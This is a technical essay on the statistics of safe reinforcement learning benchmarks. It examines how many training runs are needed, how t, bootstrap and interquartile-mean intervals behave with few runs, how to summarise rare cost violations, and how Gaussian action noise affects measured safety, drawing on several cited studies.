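Suppose that 15 of 20 runs score about 100 and the other five score zero. The mean is 75 and the half-width is 28% of it. With six failures the half-width would be 31% of the mean, so five or six complete failures in twenty would be enough to produce the 30% seen on the hardest tasks. If the 20 runs include five failures and are put in random order, there is a 40% chance that the first three all succeeded. If successful runs have a standard deviation of 5, the interval from those three will be roughly 88 to 112, which is narrow and doesn't contain the mean of 75. There is a 46% chance that exactly one of the three failed, which gives a mean of 67 and a half-width of about 143,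 too wide to be useful.

Agreement between three runs isn't good evidence that an algorithm is reliable. When failures are fairly rare, three runs will often agree, and a small standard deviation may only mean that none of them happened to fail.

The phrase "first runs" also suggests that the study added runs in one fixed order. If so, a different order would have given a different curve. Without any further training, the study could have computed the half-width for each of the 1,140 ways to choose three runs out of twenty and averaged the results. The same calculation would have shown how often three runs give a narrower interval than all twenty.

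Failed runs can make an algorithm look safer, because an agent that barely moves seldom hits anything. FOCOPS met the cost limit on Spider Lift with a cost of 1.6, but its reward was only 0.4. Something similar may have happened to PPOLag on Point Push. Its mean cost was 17.6 in the main results but 25.2 in a separate set of three runs with the same settings. Seven runs at the limit of 25 and three near zero would average 17.5, close to the main result. The costs of the individual runs would show whether this happened, and would be more informative than the mean even if it didn't.

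### Whether five runs are enough

Adding runs beyond five still narrows the interval by a large proportion. If the standard deviation stays at 17.7% of the mean, ten runs give an interval 42% narrower than five runs do, and twenty runs give one 62% narrower than five. The gains look small in percentage points, with the half-width falling by nine points from five runs to ten and by another four or five from ten to twenty. Whether they are worth the computing time depends on the size of the differences to be measured.

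Many of the differences between algorithms in CRAX are very small. In Tomilin and colleagues' main results for the easiest level, the algorithm with the highest reward within the cost limit led by less than 8% on five of the eight tasks, and by about 1% or less on three of those five.

| Task | Winner and reward | Runner-up within the limit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Pathway | P3O, 9,137 | PPOSauté, 9,095 | 0.5% |
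| Point Goal | PPOLag, 34.3 | PPOPID, 34.0 | 0.9% |
| Humanoid Velocity | PPOLag, 2,443 | PPOPID, 2,416 | 1.1% |
| Spider Lift | P3O, 16.6 | PPOLag, 15.5 | 7% |
| Humanoid Height | PPO, 5,230 | PPOSauté, 4,848 | 8% |
| Point Push | FOCOPS, 64.3 | PPOLag, 26.6 | 142% |

A typical half-width of 13% for each algorithm at ten runs is far too wide to establish a lead of 1%, and the 8% expected at twenty runs wouldn't help much. The easier tasks presumably have narrower intervals than this average, but PPOLag's two wins on this level are both by about 1%. FOCOPS's lead on Point Push, however, is so large that five runs might well have been enough to detect it.

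The win on Point Goal also depended on a tiny difference in cost. FOCOPS had the highest reward of all eight algorithms, 37.2, but a cost of 25.1 disqualified it. Four other algorithms had costs between 24.8 and 25.2. In a separate set of three runs with the same settings but only 300 million steps, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8, which would have qualified it.

The half-widths in the seed study are for a single "final score", so they don't show whether reward or cost is less certain, and the two can behave very differently. For PPOLag on Point Goal, Tomilin and colleagues tested eleven combinations of training settings with three runs each. The mean cost was always between 23.3 and 25.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.56 across the eleven means. That figure includes any effect of the settings, so the standard deviation between individual runs is probably no more than about 1, or 4% of the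 mean, much less than the 17.7% implied by the overall curve. The multiplier λ pushes the cost of every run towards the same value, but no similar mechanism keeps the rewards close to each other.

For such an algorithm, ten runs would give a cost interval with a half-width of about 0.7. That is much narrower than the intervals in OmniSafe's tables, but still too wide to separate 24.8 from 25.2. The Point Goal results are more useful for showing that five algorithms all ended up at the limit.

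### Tuning can matter more than the seed

The results so far come from runs with the same settings. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time, with three runs of each, and found that changing the clipping parameter ε had an effect far larger than the usual half-width. PPO and most of its variants limit each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. CRAX sets ε to 0.3 by default. The table below gives the mean reward and then the mean cost on Point Push after 300 million steps.

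| Algorithm | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3, cost 24.6 | 74.7, cost 25.1 | 81.2, cost 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4, cost 25.2 | 75.3, cost 24.9 | 81.4, cost 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0, cost 25.3 | 66.7, cost 25.4 | 82.1, cost 25.9 |

FOCOPS doesn't use this kind of clipping and had a reward of 50.3 at its default settings. That is higher than the rewards of the other three when their ε is 0.3, and much lower when their ε is 0.1.

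Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even with only three runs. The change more than doubled the reward of all three algorithms, their means at 0.1 are within one point of each other, and the rewards at 0.2 fall between those before and after the change. Raising the bonus for random exploration from 0.005 to 0.02 also brought all three algorithms to between 70 and 75. The default settings came from a library tuned for locomotion without constraints, and they evidently suit Point Push badly.

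More seeds at the default ε would not have revealed any of this. In the main results, PPOLag's mean reward on Point Push is 26.6 with that setting. A hundred runs would have produced a narrow interval around a similar number, and a reader could easily have concluded that PPOLag is a weak algorithm for the task. With computing time for nine runs, three at each of three values of ε would have been a much better choice here than nine at the default.

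The comparison with FOCOPS is not entirely fair, because FOCOPS also has settings that can be tuned. Lowering its coefficient for penalising large policy changes from 1.5 to 0.5 raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2 in runs of 500 million steps. The tuned PPO variants still scored about ten points higher, in fewer steps. Under the strict cost rule, however, only PPOLag would replace FOCOPS as the winner, because the costs of PPOPID and P3O were too high, at 25.1 and 25.9.

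Seed noise can also look like a tuning effect. Tomilin and colleagues report that the settings specific to the safety methods change reward by a factor of at most about 2.5, with the initial penalty in P3O as their example. On Reacher Reach, P3O's reward was 66.5 with an initial penalty of 0.001, 31.4 with the default of 0.01 and 76.5 with 0.1. It would be odd for the penalty to halve the reward only in the middle of its range. In the main results, P3O with the same default settings had a reward of 98.6, about three times the 31.4 from the three-run test. The difference between two sets of runs with identical settings is therefore larger than the supposed effect of the setting.

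Differences between seeds may not explain all of this gap. PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS also did worse on Reacher Reach in the three-run test than in the main results, which suggests a systematic difference. The main text describes scores from 128 evaluation episodes, while an appendix describes sums from episodes played during training, so the two tables may not measure the same thing. Whatever the cause, 31.4 is a poor baseline for judging the other settings.

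A similar dip for PPOPID on Point Push did also appear in the main results, where its reward was 17.2. In the comparison of settings, its reward at the defaults was 20.8, lower than at any of the four alternatives tested.

### Safety verdicts from three runs

Three-run comparisons remain common in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded data without trying out actions during training. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) introduce O3SRL, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between several fixed values of the multiplier λ while it trains. They compared it with eight other methods on eight tasks, using three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes per trained policy. The cost limit was 5, much stricter than the usual 25. They divided each cost by the limit, so a value above 1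 is a breach, and reported the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds.

O3SRL was the only method with a mean cost below the limit on all eight tasks. On BallCircle, where a ball has to follow a circular path within a safe region, its cost was 0.06 ± 0.07. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only three runs. The t interval extends from below zero to 0.23, nearly four times the mean, and a variant of O3SRL with ten values of λ instead of five had a cost of 0.28. But all of these values are far below the limit of 1, so a rough estimate is enough to conclude that O3SRL stays within the limit on BallCircle.

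The conclusion is much weaker for DroneRun, in which a simulated drone earns reward for flying fast along a course with a boundary on each side. O3SRL's cost there was 0.68 ± 1.18. For three runs with a mean of 0.68, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.68 × √3, or 1.18, so one of the trained policies must have had a cost of about 2.04, twice the limit, and the other two a cost of almost zero.

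One of the three policies was unsafe on a task that counts as a success for O3SRL. With three runs, the t interval for the mean extends to 3.6 times the limit. Three runs are too few to tell whether such failures occur in one run out of three or one out of twenty.

The same calculation applies to rival methods such as CPQ, which treats actions missing from the data as risky. CPQ had a cost of 1.11 ± 1.92 on BallCircle and 2.35 ± 4.08 on DroneRun. Apart from rounding, these standard deviations are also the maximum possible for their means, so on each task two policies had almost no cost and one exceeded the limit. Its cost was about 3.3 times the limit on BallCircle and 7 times the limit on DroneRun.

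| Method and task | Reported cost ÷ limit | Costs of the three runs, reconstructed | Verdict from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL, DroneRun | 0.68 ± 1.18 | 0, 0, 2.04 | safe |
| CPQ, BallCircle | 1.11 ± 1.92 | 0, 0, 3.33 | unsafe |
| CPQ, DroneRun | 2.35 ± 4.08 | 0, 0, 7.05 | unsafe |

All three rows have the same number of safe and unsafe policies. The verdicts differ because a single bad run raises the mean of three runs above the limit only if its cost is more than three times the limit. The verdicts therefore reflect the severity of a violation, which is reasonable to measure, but not how often a policy breaks the limit.

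The reward comparison on BallCircle is more robust. Chemingui and colleagues give two sets of figures for it, one in their results table and another in the discussion, possibly left over from earlier runs. In the table, O3SRL has a reward of 0.62 ± 0.01, against 0.33 ± 0.02 for CAPS, which switches between policies trained in advance, and 0.32 ± 0.05 for FISOR, which aims for no violations at all. The discussion gives 0.65 ± 0.01 for O3SRL, 0.23 ± 0.17 for CAPS and 0.27 ± 0.15 for FISOR. O3SRL is well ahead in both sets, but its reward is more than double that of the other two methods only in the discussion. CAPS's standard deviation is more than eight times as large in the discussion as in the table.

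## How t, bootstrap and interquartile-mean intervals behave with few runs

The coverage of a confidence interval is how often it contains the true value. With three runs, the coverage of common error bars varies from 58% to 95%, even when the run averages follow a normal distribution.

Suppose three runs have mean costs of 15, 20 and 28, and the limit is 25. Their mean is 21, with a standard deviation of 6.6 and a standard error of 3.8.

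| Error bar | Range | Coverage with three normally distributed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± 1 standard error | 17.2 to 24.8 | 58% |
| 95% percentile bootstrap | 15 to 28 | 75% |
| Mean ± 1 standard deviation | 14.4 to 27.6 | 77% |
| Mean ± 1.96 standard errors | 13.6 to 28.4 | 81% |
| 95% Student t interval | 4.7 to 37.3 | 95% |

Only the standard error bar lies entirely below the limit. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would conclude that the algorithm is safe, but three runs like these are not enough to tell whether it is.

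Apart from the bootstrap, the coverage figures come from one formula. Take the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, and divide it by the standard error. For three normally distributed runs, the probability that this ratio lies between −x and x is

x/√(2 + x²).

If results are normally distributed across runs, an interval of ±1 standard error around the mean of three runs contains the true mean 58% of the time. Coverage is 77% for ±1 standard deviation, which equals √3 standard errors, and 81% for ±1.96 standard errors. Reaching 95% takes ±4.303 standard errors, the t multiplier for three runs.

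The coverage of the 1.96 rule improves fairly quickly with more runs, reaching 88% with five and 92% with ten. The coverage of the standard deviation bar rises to 91% with five runs and 99% with ten, because extra runs don't narrow the bar.

### What the bootstrap can do with three values

The percentile bootstrap, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, draws n values at random with replacement from the n observed results, so a result can appear more than once or not at all. It computes the mean of this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means are the ends of the 95% interval.

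With three runs, the bootstrap has only 27 equally likely draws. One of them picks the lowest run all three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% interval is the lowest run. By the same argument, the upper end is the highest run. The interval is therefore the range of the data, and a 99% interval would be the same.

If the distribution is symmetric, each run is equally likely to fall above or below its centre. The range of three runs misses the centre only when all three fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The coverage is therefore 75%, whatever the variance.

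Skewed costs make this worse. If run costs follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 63% of runs have a cost below the true mean. All three runs fall below it 25% of the time and above it only 5% of the time. Coverage falls to 70%, and when the interval misses the true mean, it is usually too low, which is dangerous because it understates the cost.

Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, and the t interval when a plot of the results looks roughly normal. They say the bootstrap's drawback is that it needs more data to produce tight intervals. With three runs, however, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. If the runs are drawn from a normal distribution, it is on average less than two fifths as wide as the t interval, because it leaves out most of the uncertainty. Three runs are also too few to show whether the distribution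 is normal. The t interval is the better choice at this size if there is outside reason to expect roughly normal results, such as a large earlier study of the same algorithm.

Neither the t interval nor the bootstrap can correct for a kind of failure that the sample doesn't contain. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with deep Q-learning on PuddleWorld, a navigation task in which about 5% of runs perform very badly. In their example, all ten runs went well, and four intervals computed from them, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, missed the true mean as estimated from 250 runs. At that failure rate, a sample of ten contains no bad run about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

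The Bernstein interval, which makes very weak assumptions about the distribution, did contain the true mean, but it covered more than half of the mean's possible values. Detecting a difference between deep Q-learning and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with this interval and 30 with the bootstrap.

For this task, they found about 20 runs sufficient for accurate bootstrap intervals. That may have been true of their sample, but it seems optimistic. If 5% of runs fail, a set of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no failures, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

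### Pooling runs across tasks

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks, and a summary over all of them can be more certain than the result on any one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed the stratified bootstrap and the interquartile mean for such summaries, and both have since become common in reinforcement learning.

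Agarwal and colleagues mainly studied Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent may take only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs per game and compared algorithms by their median score over the games. Agarwal's team trained five published algorithms 100 times on each game, scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and an average human as 1, and then drew small sets of runs to see how much the published figures could have varied.

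Published medians had put one variant of the Rainbow algorithm, OTR, ahead of another, DER, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. Another algorithm, CURL, had also appeared to beat DER, mainly because the two were scored differently. The CURL results were the best of ten evaluations during training, and DER scored far above them when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to it. A confidence interval helps with error from having few runs, as in the OTR ranking, but it doesn't correct for a difference in scoring. A hundred runs of CURL would have made the estimate more precise, but the score would still have been inflated.

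The stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game, keeping the original number of runs per game, and then recomputes the summary over all games. Agarwal and colleagues repeated this 50,000 times for each interval. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the summary uses 260 scores instead of the ten from a single game.

To check coverage, they trained DER another 100 times per game and treated the value computed from all 200 runs as the true value. They then drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that value. For summaries over the 26 games, ten runs per game gave good coverage, while intervals from three runs were too narrow. For the mean score on a single game, coverage close to 95% required at least 20 to 30 runs, and on many games it was still too low with 30.

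With three runs per game, bootstrap intervals are too narrow even across 26 games, because resampling n values from n observed values understates their variance by a factor of (n − 1)/n. That factor is 2/3 in every game, so the interval for the overall mean is about 18% too narrow however many games there are. If the overall mean is normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of about 89% with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten. Multiplying the half-width by √(n/(n − 1)) would correct most of this. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal confidence level, which has a similar effect for a summary over many games but can't help with three runs on one task.

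These intervals treat the 26 games as fixed, so they describe only what would happen if someone repeated the training on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games in a larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic about the bootstrap. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small classic tasks, such as Mountain Car, which gave them nearly exact distributions from which to draw simulated studies. They drew 1,000 studies at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm on each task, and computed bootstrap intervals for every algorithm's average over the tasks. With all tasks weighted equally, the intervals missed the true average too often in small studies. The researchers advise against relying on the bootstrap for general benchmarks with fewer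 than 100 runs per algorithm on each task.

The findings for ten runs and 100 runs conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies used different tests. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a 95% interval for one algorithm contains the true value. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to contain their true values simultaneously, since a ranking depends on all of them. They therefore divided the permitted error of 5% by 112, the number of combinations, which leaves 0.045% for each interval. The ends of such an interval depend on the most extreme resamples, and ten runs contain very little information about extremes. Jordan and colleagues also used means, which remain sensitive to rare bad runs.

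Reliable intervals may still be too wide to be useful. At 100 runs with equal weights, the average width was 0.15 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and distinguishing the best algorithm from those with similar scores could take hundreds or thousands of runs. In an appendix, Jordan and colleagues repeated the analysis with intervals based on the t distribution. These were wider, partly because they allowed for uncertainty in the scores used to put the tasks on a common scale.

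Safe reinforcement learning papers typically judge each task separately, from three to ten runs. The relevant comparison is with single games, which needed 20 to 30 runs or more. Pooling results across tasks isn't appropriate for these judgments, because a low cost on one task can't make up for a breach on another.

### Why trimming suits reward better than cost

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results. Agarwal and colleagues calculate it after pooling all runs on all tasks. With 260 scores, that means dropping the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averaging the remaining 130.

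There is a good case for using the interquartile mean for reward. In the larger Atari comparison, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, and results like that can dominate a plain mean. The median avoids this problem but ignores too much, since an algorithm could score zero on almost half of the games without changing it. Those zeros would sharply lower the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one set of runs to another, and it has much less bias in small samples. For one algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, while the expected interquartile mean differed by only 0.006.

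Patterson and colleagues accept this argument for collections of tasks, where some games are trivially easy and others nearly impossible, but they object to trimming runs on a single task. In Lunar Lander, a few of their deep Q-learning agents flew away and collected huge penalties until time ran out. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Those runs are part of how the algorithm behaves, and trimming removes them. Jordan and colleagues use the mean for the same reason.

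The interquartile mean discards the highest costs, which are often the reason for measuring cost at all. If eight of ten runs have a cost of 5 and two have a cost of 200, the interquartile mean drops both bad runs and is 5, while the mean is 44. With a limit of 25, the algorithm would look very safe by the interquartile mean but be well over the limit by the mean.

A bootstrap interval gives some warning here. Some resamples contain more than two bad runs, so the 95% interval for the interquartile mean extends from 5 to 102.5. But this warning can disappear with more runs. Suppose that 18 of 20 runs have a cost of 5 and two have a cost of 300. The mean is 34.5, still over the limit. The interquartile mean drops five runs at each end, so a resample needs at least six bad runs to raise it above 5. That happens only 1.1% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 5 to 5. This interval is correct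 for the interquartile mean, which is 5 if one run in ten fails, but it doesn't show whether the average cost meets the limit.

Pooling costs over tasks creates the same problem on a larger scale. If an algorithm breaks the limit on two of eight tasks and has low costs on the other six, all its violations could fall in the top quarter of the pooled costs. The interquartile mean would then be calculated only from safe runs.

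Researchers can also remove bad runs before computing any statistic. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known soft actor-critic experiment on HalfCheetah, using 30 runs instead of the original five. After adding an exploration phase that the original paper hadn't described, they matched its average, but their runs varied more. They came close to the original spread only by picking the best five seeds out of 30. Selecting seeds can therefore make an algorithm look much more stable than it is, though this doesn't prove that the original researchers did so, since five unselected runs can also agree by luck.

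### Summaries that keep the worst runs

Several other summaries are available for cost. For the ten runs above, with two costs of 200, they give the following results.

| Summary | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 5 | 5 to 102.5 (bootstrap) |
| Mean | 44 | −14.8 to 102.8 (Student t) |
| Share of runs over the limit | 20% | 2.5% to 55.6% (exact binomial) |
| Mean of the worst half | 83 | 5 to 200 (bootstrap) |
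| Worst run | 200 | |

The mean is the natural choice because the constraint is on expected cost, but its t interval again includes impossible negative costs. If a run's cost could only be 5 or 200, an exact interval for the failure rate would give a range of 9.9 to 113.4 for the mean. This range extends 34 points below the estimate and 69 above it, which suits skewed costs better than the symmetric t interval does.

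Real costs take many values, so that shortcut is rarely available. A common substitute is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which shifts the percentiles to allow for skew. In theory it is more accurate than the plain percentile method, but Agarwal and colleagues found it less effective with few runs, presumably because a small sample also gives a poor estimate of the skew. The upper end of an interval computed from ten skewed costs is best treated as a rough guide.

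The interval for the share of runs over the limit is much more dependable. If k of n independent runs have a true average cost above the limit, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method gives a 95% interval for the probability that a new run will too. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the distribution of costs, even if the distribution is skewed or includes rare catastrophes. Jordan and colleagues used the same method to put error bars on their bootstrap failure rates.

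The resulting intervals are wide. If none of three runs breaks the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 71%. With no failures in ten runs, the upper end is 31%, and with none in twenty it is 17%. For O3SRL on DroneRun, where one of three policies was over the limit, the interval runs from 0.8% to 91%. The same method can also count bad episodes of one fixed policy, but the interval then applies only to that policy.

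This summary counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 2,000, and the verdict on a run near the limit may depend on which episodes the researchers happened to test. Both weaknesses matter for Lagrangian algorithms, because about half of their runs may be just over the limit without being noticeably more harmful. The share is most informative when good and bad runs are clearly separated, which is also when trimming distorts the results most.

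The worst run is the easiest summary to report, but it tends to get worse as runs are added. The worst of ten runs lies beyond the 90th percentile of the algorithm's cost distribution 65% of the time, and reaching that percentile with 95% confidence takes 29 runs. Comparing the worst of three runs for one algorithm with the worst of ten for another would therefore be unfair to the algorithm with more runs. Tolerance intervals, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for describing individual agents, are based on the same reasoning. A tolerance interval is designed to contain a stated share of all agents, such as 90%, so unlike a confidence interval it doesn't shrink to a point as runs accumulate.

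Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, uses more of the tail than a single run. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) define it in two steps for a random cost Z. The value at risk is the cost that Z exceeds with probability α, and CVaR is the average cost from that point upwards:

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)].

With α = 0.5, CVaR is the mean of the worst half. Eckel and colleagues report it beside the mean, which can hide rare severe events. They also propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in an episode. In one of their examples, two paths through a hazardous area have similar total costs, but their longest unsafe stretches are eight and three steps.

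Their results come from three runs with 100 test episodes each, so it is important to specify whether the tail consists of episodes or runs. CVaR over episodes describes how badly the trained policies sometimes behave, but not how often training produces a bad policy. A smaller α focuses on worse events but leaves fewer of them to average. With ten runs and α = 0.1, CVaR over runs is the worst run's result.

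The performance profiles that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for reward would also work well for cost. A performance profile plots, for every possible score, the fraction of runs that exceed it. For costs on one task, a single curve would show the share of runs over 25, the share over 100 and the worst run. Readers could then see whether a mean cost of 44 came from moderately high costs in ten runs or very high costs in two.

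### Runs that never succeed

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, had to deal with a different kind of failed run. Their method trains walking robots with as few falls as possible, using a recovery controller that takes over when the robot is close to losing its balance. They compared it with several other methods on three simulated robots, using ten seeds each. The tables contain means and standard deviations, and the plots show interquartile means with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals.

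Reporting both the mean and the interquartile mean is useful because the number of falls varies enormously between runs. On HalfCheetah, Recovery RL had 1,298 ± 2,492 falls in one batch of runs and 2,852 ± 4,883 in a second batch of ten runs, with the same setting for when the recovery controller takes over. The second mean is more than double the first, but with standard deviations this large, such a difference could easily arise by chance. An interquartile mean would be steadier, but it would leave out the runs with the most falls.

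Their main measure is the number of falls before an agent reaches a set reward and stays there for a while. Some agents never meet this criterion, and leaving out their runs would make an unreliable method look better than it is. Counting all falls during training instead would make an agent that lies motionless look safest.

Daneshmand and colleagues treat these runs as censored, a term from survival analysis. For a censored run, researchers know only that success takes more falls than those seen so far. They report how many of the ten runs succeeded, the interquartile mean over the successful ones, and a lower bound that includes all ten.

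On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer succeeded in three runs out of ten, and Safe Legged, a method that penalises the agent whenever the recovery controller acts, succeeded in five. These counts were compared with Fisher's exact test, which takes the total of eight successes as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly between two groups of ten. Chance would divide them evenly, four and four, 35% of the time, and every other division is at least as uneven as three and five, so p = 0.65. The counts are therefore almost no evidence that either method succeeds more often. A competing method would need nine successes out of ten, against SafeExplorer's three, to bring p below 0.05. The difference was clear on the four-legged Ant robot, where SafeExplorer succeeded in all ten runs and each of the five main competing methods succeeded in none, giving a p-value of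 about 0.00001.

The difference in falls among successful HalfCheetah runs looks more decisive. SafeExplorer's three successful runs had between 11 and 47 falls, and Safe Legged's five had between 80 and 698. If the methods didn't differ, SafeExplorer would have the three lowest of the eight values only once in 56 times. But this compares the 30% of SafeExplorer runs that succeeded with the 50% of Safe Legged runs that did, and successful runs may be unusual in other ways. SafeExplorer's bootstrap interval also uses only three values, so it covers their full range, from 11 to 47. Daneshmand and colleagues don't present this comparison as a main result.

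Success counts depend on how success is defined. On Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, SafeExplorer succeeded in all ten runs and plain PPO in five (Fisher's test, p = 0.03). A run counted as a success only if the agent's average reward stayed above the threshold for a set period. Without that requirement, PPO would also have succeeded in all ten runs.

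## Gaussian action noise in training and in testing

Safe reinforcement learning algorithms that control continuous quantities, such as the force of a motor, commonly use a Gaussian policy. In state s, a network computes a mean action μ(s), and the policy adds random noise to it:

action = μ(s) + σz.

At every step, the agent adds noise σz to the policy's mean action, where z is a new draw from the standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the action. Some algorithms fix σ in advance and others adjust it during training. The noise makes the agent try actions close to the mean, which is how it finds better ones. After training, a tester can set σ to zero, which makes the policy deterministic, so the agent always takes the mean action.

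If testers sample the actions, Gaussian noise makes episodes of one policy differ even from the same start state. This adds to the within-run variance W, whose effect on a run's average shrinks with more episodes. During training, different noise gives each run different experience, so the runs learn different mean actions. This adds to the between-run variance B, which remains even if testers add episodes or turn off the noise during testing.

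### A policy close to a safety boundary

Suppose a policy's mean action always lies 0.2 inside a safety boundary, each crossing has a cost of 1, and an episode has 1,000 independent steps. With Gaussian action noise of σ = 0.1, the boundary is two standard deviations from the mean, so the action crosses it with probability p = 2.3% at each step. The number of crossings per episode has mean 1,000p and standard deviation √(1,000p(1 − p)).

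| Distance to boundary | Noise level σ | Expected cost, sampled actions | Standard deviation across episodes | Cost of the mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 252 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 34.5 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.10 | 13.9 | 3.7 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same mean action, but their expected costs differ by a factor of 11. Noise therefore changes the expected cost as well as the spread of costs. Testing for more episodes estimates 22.8 or 252 more precisely, but it doesn't bring either estimate closer to zero, the cost of the mean action.

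Small changes in noise can also determine whether a policy meets the cost limit. With a limit of 25, the policy in the first row is safe, but raising σ by 2%, to 0.102, brings its expected cost up to the limit. At 0.11 it is well over. If an algorithm learns σ, its runs may finish with slightly different noise levels, and their results will then differ in sampled tests even if their mean actions are identical.

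The last two rows show the effect of training. Three runs that learned distances of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 would have true costs of about 36, 23 and 14, with a standard deviation of 11. In a study of ten runs that vary this much, with 100 test episodes each, differences between runs would contribute about 3.5 to the standard error of the mean cost, and noise in the test episodes only about 0.15. Testing the mean action would give a cost of zero for every run and would not show that some runs stay closer to the boundary than others.

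A Lagrangian algorithm would respond to the noise during training. Its multiplier λ rises until the sampled cost falls to about 25, which requires a distance of 1.96σ from the boundary, or 0.196 with σ = 0.1 and 0.588 with σ = 0.3. Both policies would then have the same cost in a sampled test, but the noisier one would have to stay three times as far from the boundary and would probably earn less reward. In that case, an effect of noise on safety would appear in the results as a difference in reward.

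### Correlated steps

The noise draws are independent, but the steps of a real task usually aren't, because one violation tends to lead to more. This dependence can increase the spread of costs. If each noise draw in the first row lasted for ten steps instead of one, the expected cost would still be 22.8, but there would be only 100 independent draws, each with a possible cost of 10, and the standard deviation would grow from 4.7 to 15. If one draw lasted for the whole episode, the cost would be zero in about 98% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 149.

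Correlation can also change the mean. If a crossing leaves the robot off balance and raises the probability of another crossing at the next step from 2.3% to 50%, the expected cost rises to about 43 and the standard deviation to about 11. A policy that corrects strongly after each crossing would have the opposite effect. The formula for independent steps therefore gives a poor estimate of the spread in a real task, which is better measured from the totals of whole episodes.

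### When the mean action is the unsafe one

Switching off the noise can make a policy less safe. If the mean action lies 0.05 beyond the boundary, the deterministic policy crosses it at every step and has a cost of 1,000. With σ = 0.1, about 31% of the sampled actions land on the safe side, and the expected cost falls to 691.

Suppose, more realistically, that a robot gets stuck against an obstacle in one episode out of 50, with 800 steps left. Each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, and the mean action keeps pushing the robot forward. With the deterministic policy, the robot stays there until the episode ends, so the average cost is 16 and the standard deviation across episodes is 112. If sampled actions free the robot with a probability of 10% per step, contact lasts about ten steps and the average cost is 0.2. In this example, removing the noise increases both the cost and the spread,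 and a test of 20 episodes would miss the problem about two times in three.

### CostSwimmer: switching the noise off after training

In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a fixed noise level, then tested them with and without the noise. One task was CostSwimmer, in which a simulated swimmer moves by turning two joints. Each action must be between −1 and 1. If the policy chooses an action outside this range, the simulator uses the nearest allowed action and counts the distance between the two as a cost. An episode has 100 steps, and the cost limit is 50.

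They tested two versions of their algorithm. One is an ordinary Gaussian policy, which adds new noise to the action at every step. The other adds noise to the weights of a deterministic policy at the start of each episode and keeps those weights until the episode ends. For each version, they tried noise variances of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They trained five runs per setting, each with 3,000 updates of 100 episodes, and plotted means with 95% confidence intervals.

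The more noise a policy had been trained with, the more its cost changed when the noise was switched off, whether the noise was in the actions or the weights. The change in reward also grew with the noise level, but for noise in the weights this held only where the policy had learned to perform reasonably well. A second task, CostHopper, gave similar results.

The cost depends so strongly on noise partly because of how it is defined. The table below gives the expected cost of a 100-step episode for two Gaussian policies. One has mean actions of 0 for both joints, at the centre of the range, and the other has mean actions of 1, at the edge. Both have zero cost without noise.

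| Noise variance | σ | Cost with mean actions at the centre | Cost with mean actions at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 31 | 72 |

If a policy uses the full strength of both joints, noise with a variance of 0.5 would be enough on its own to reach the cost limit. The distance from the allowed range is a convex function of the action, so in any given state, zero-mean noise can raise the expected cost but can't lower it. Noise could still raise or lower the total cost of an episode, because it also changes which states the swimmer reaches.

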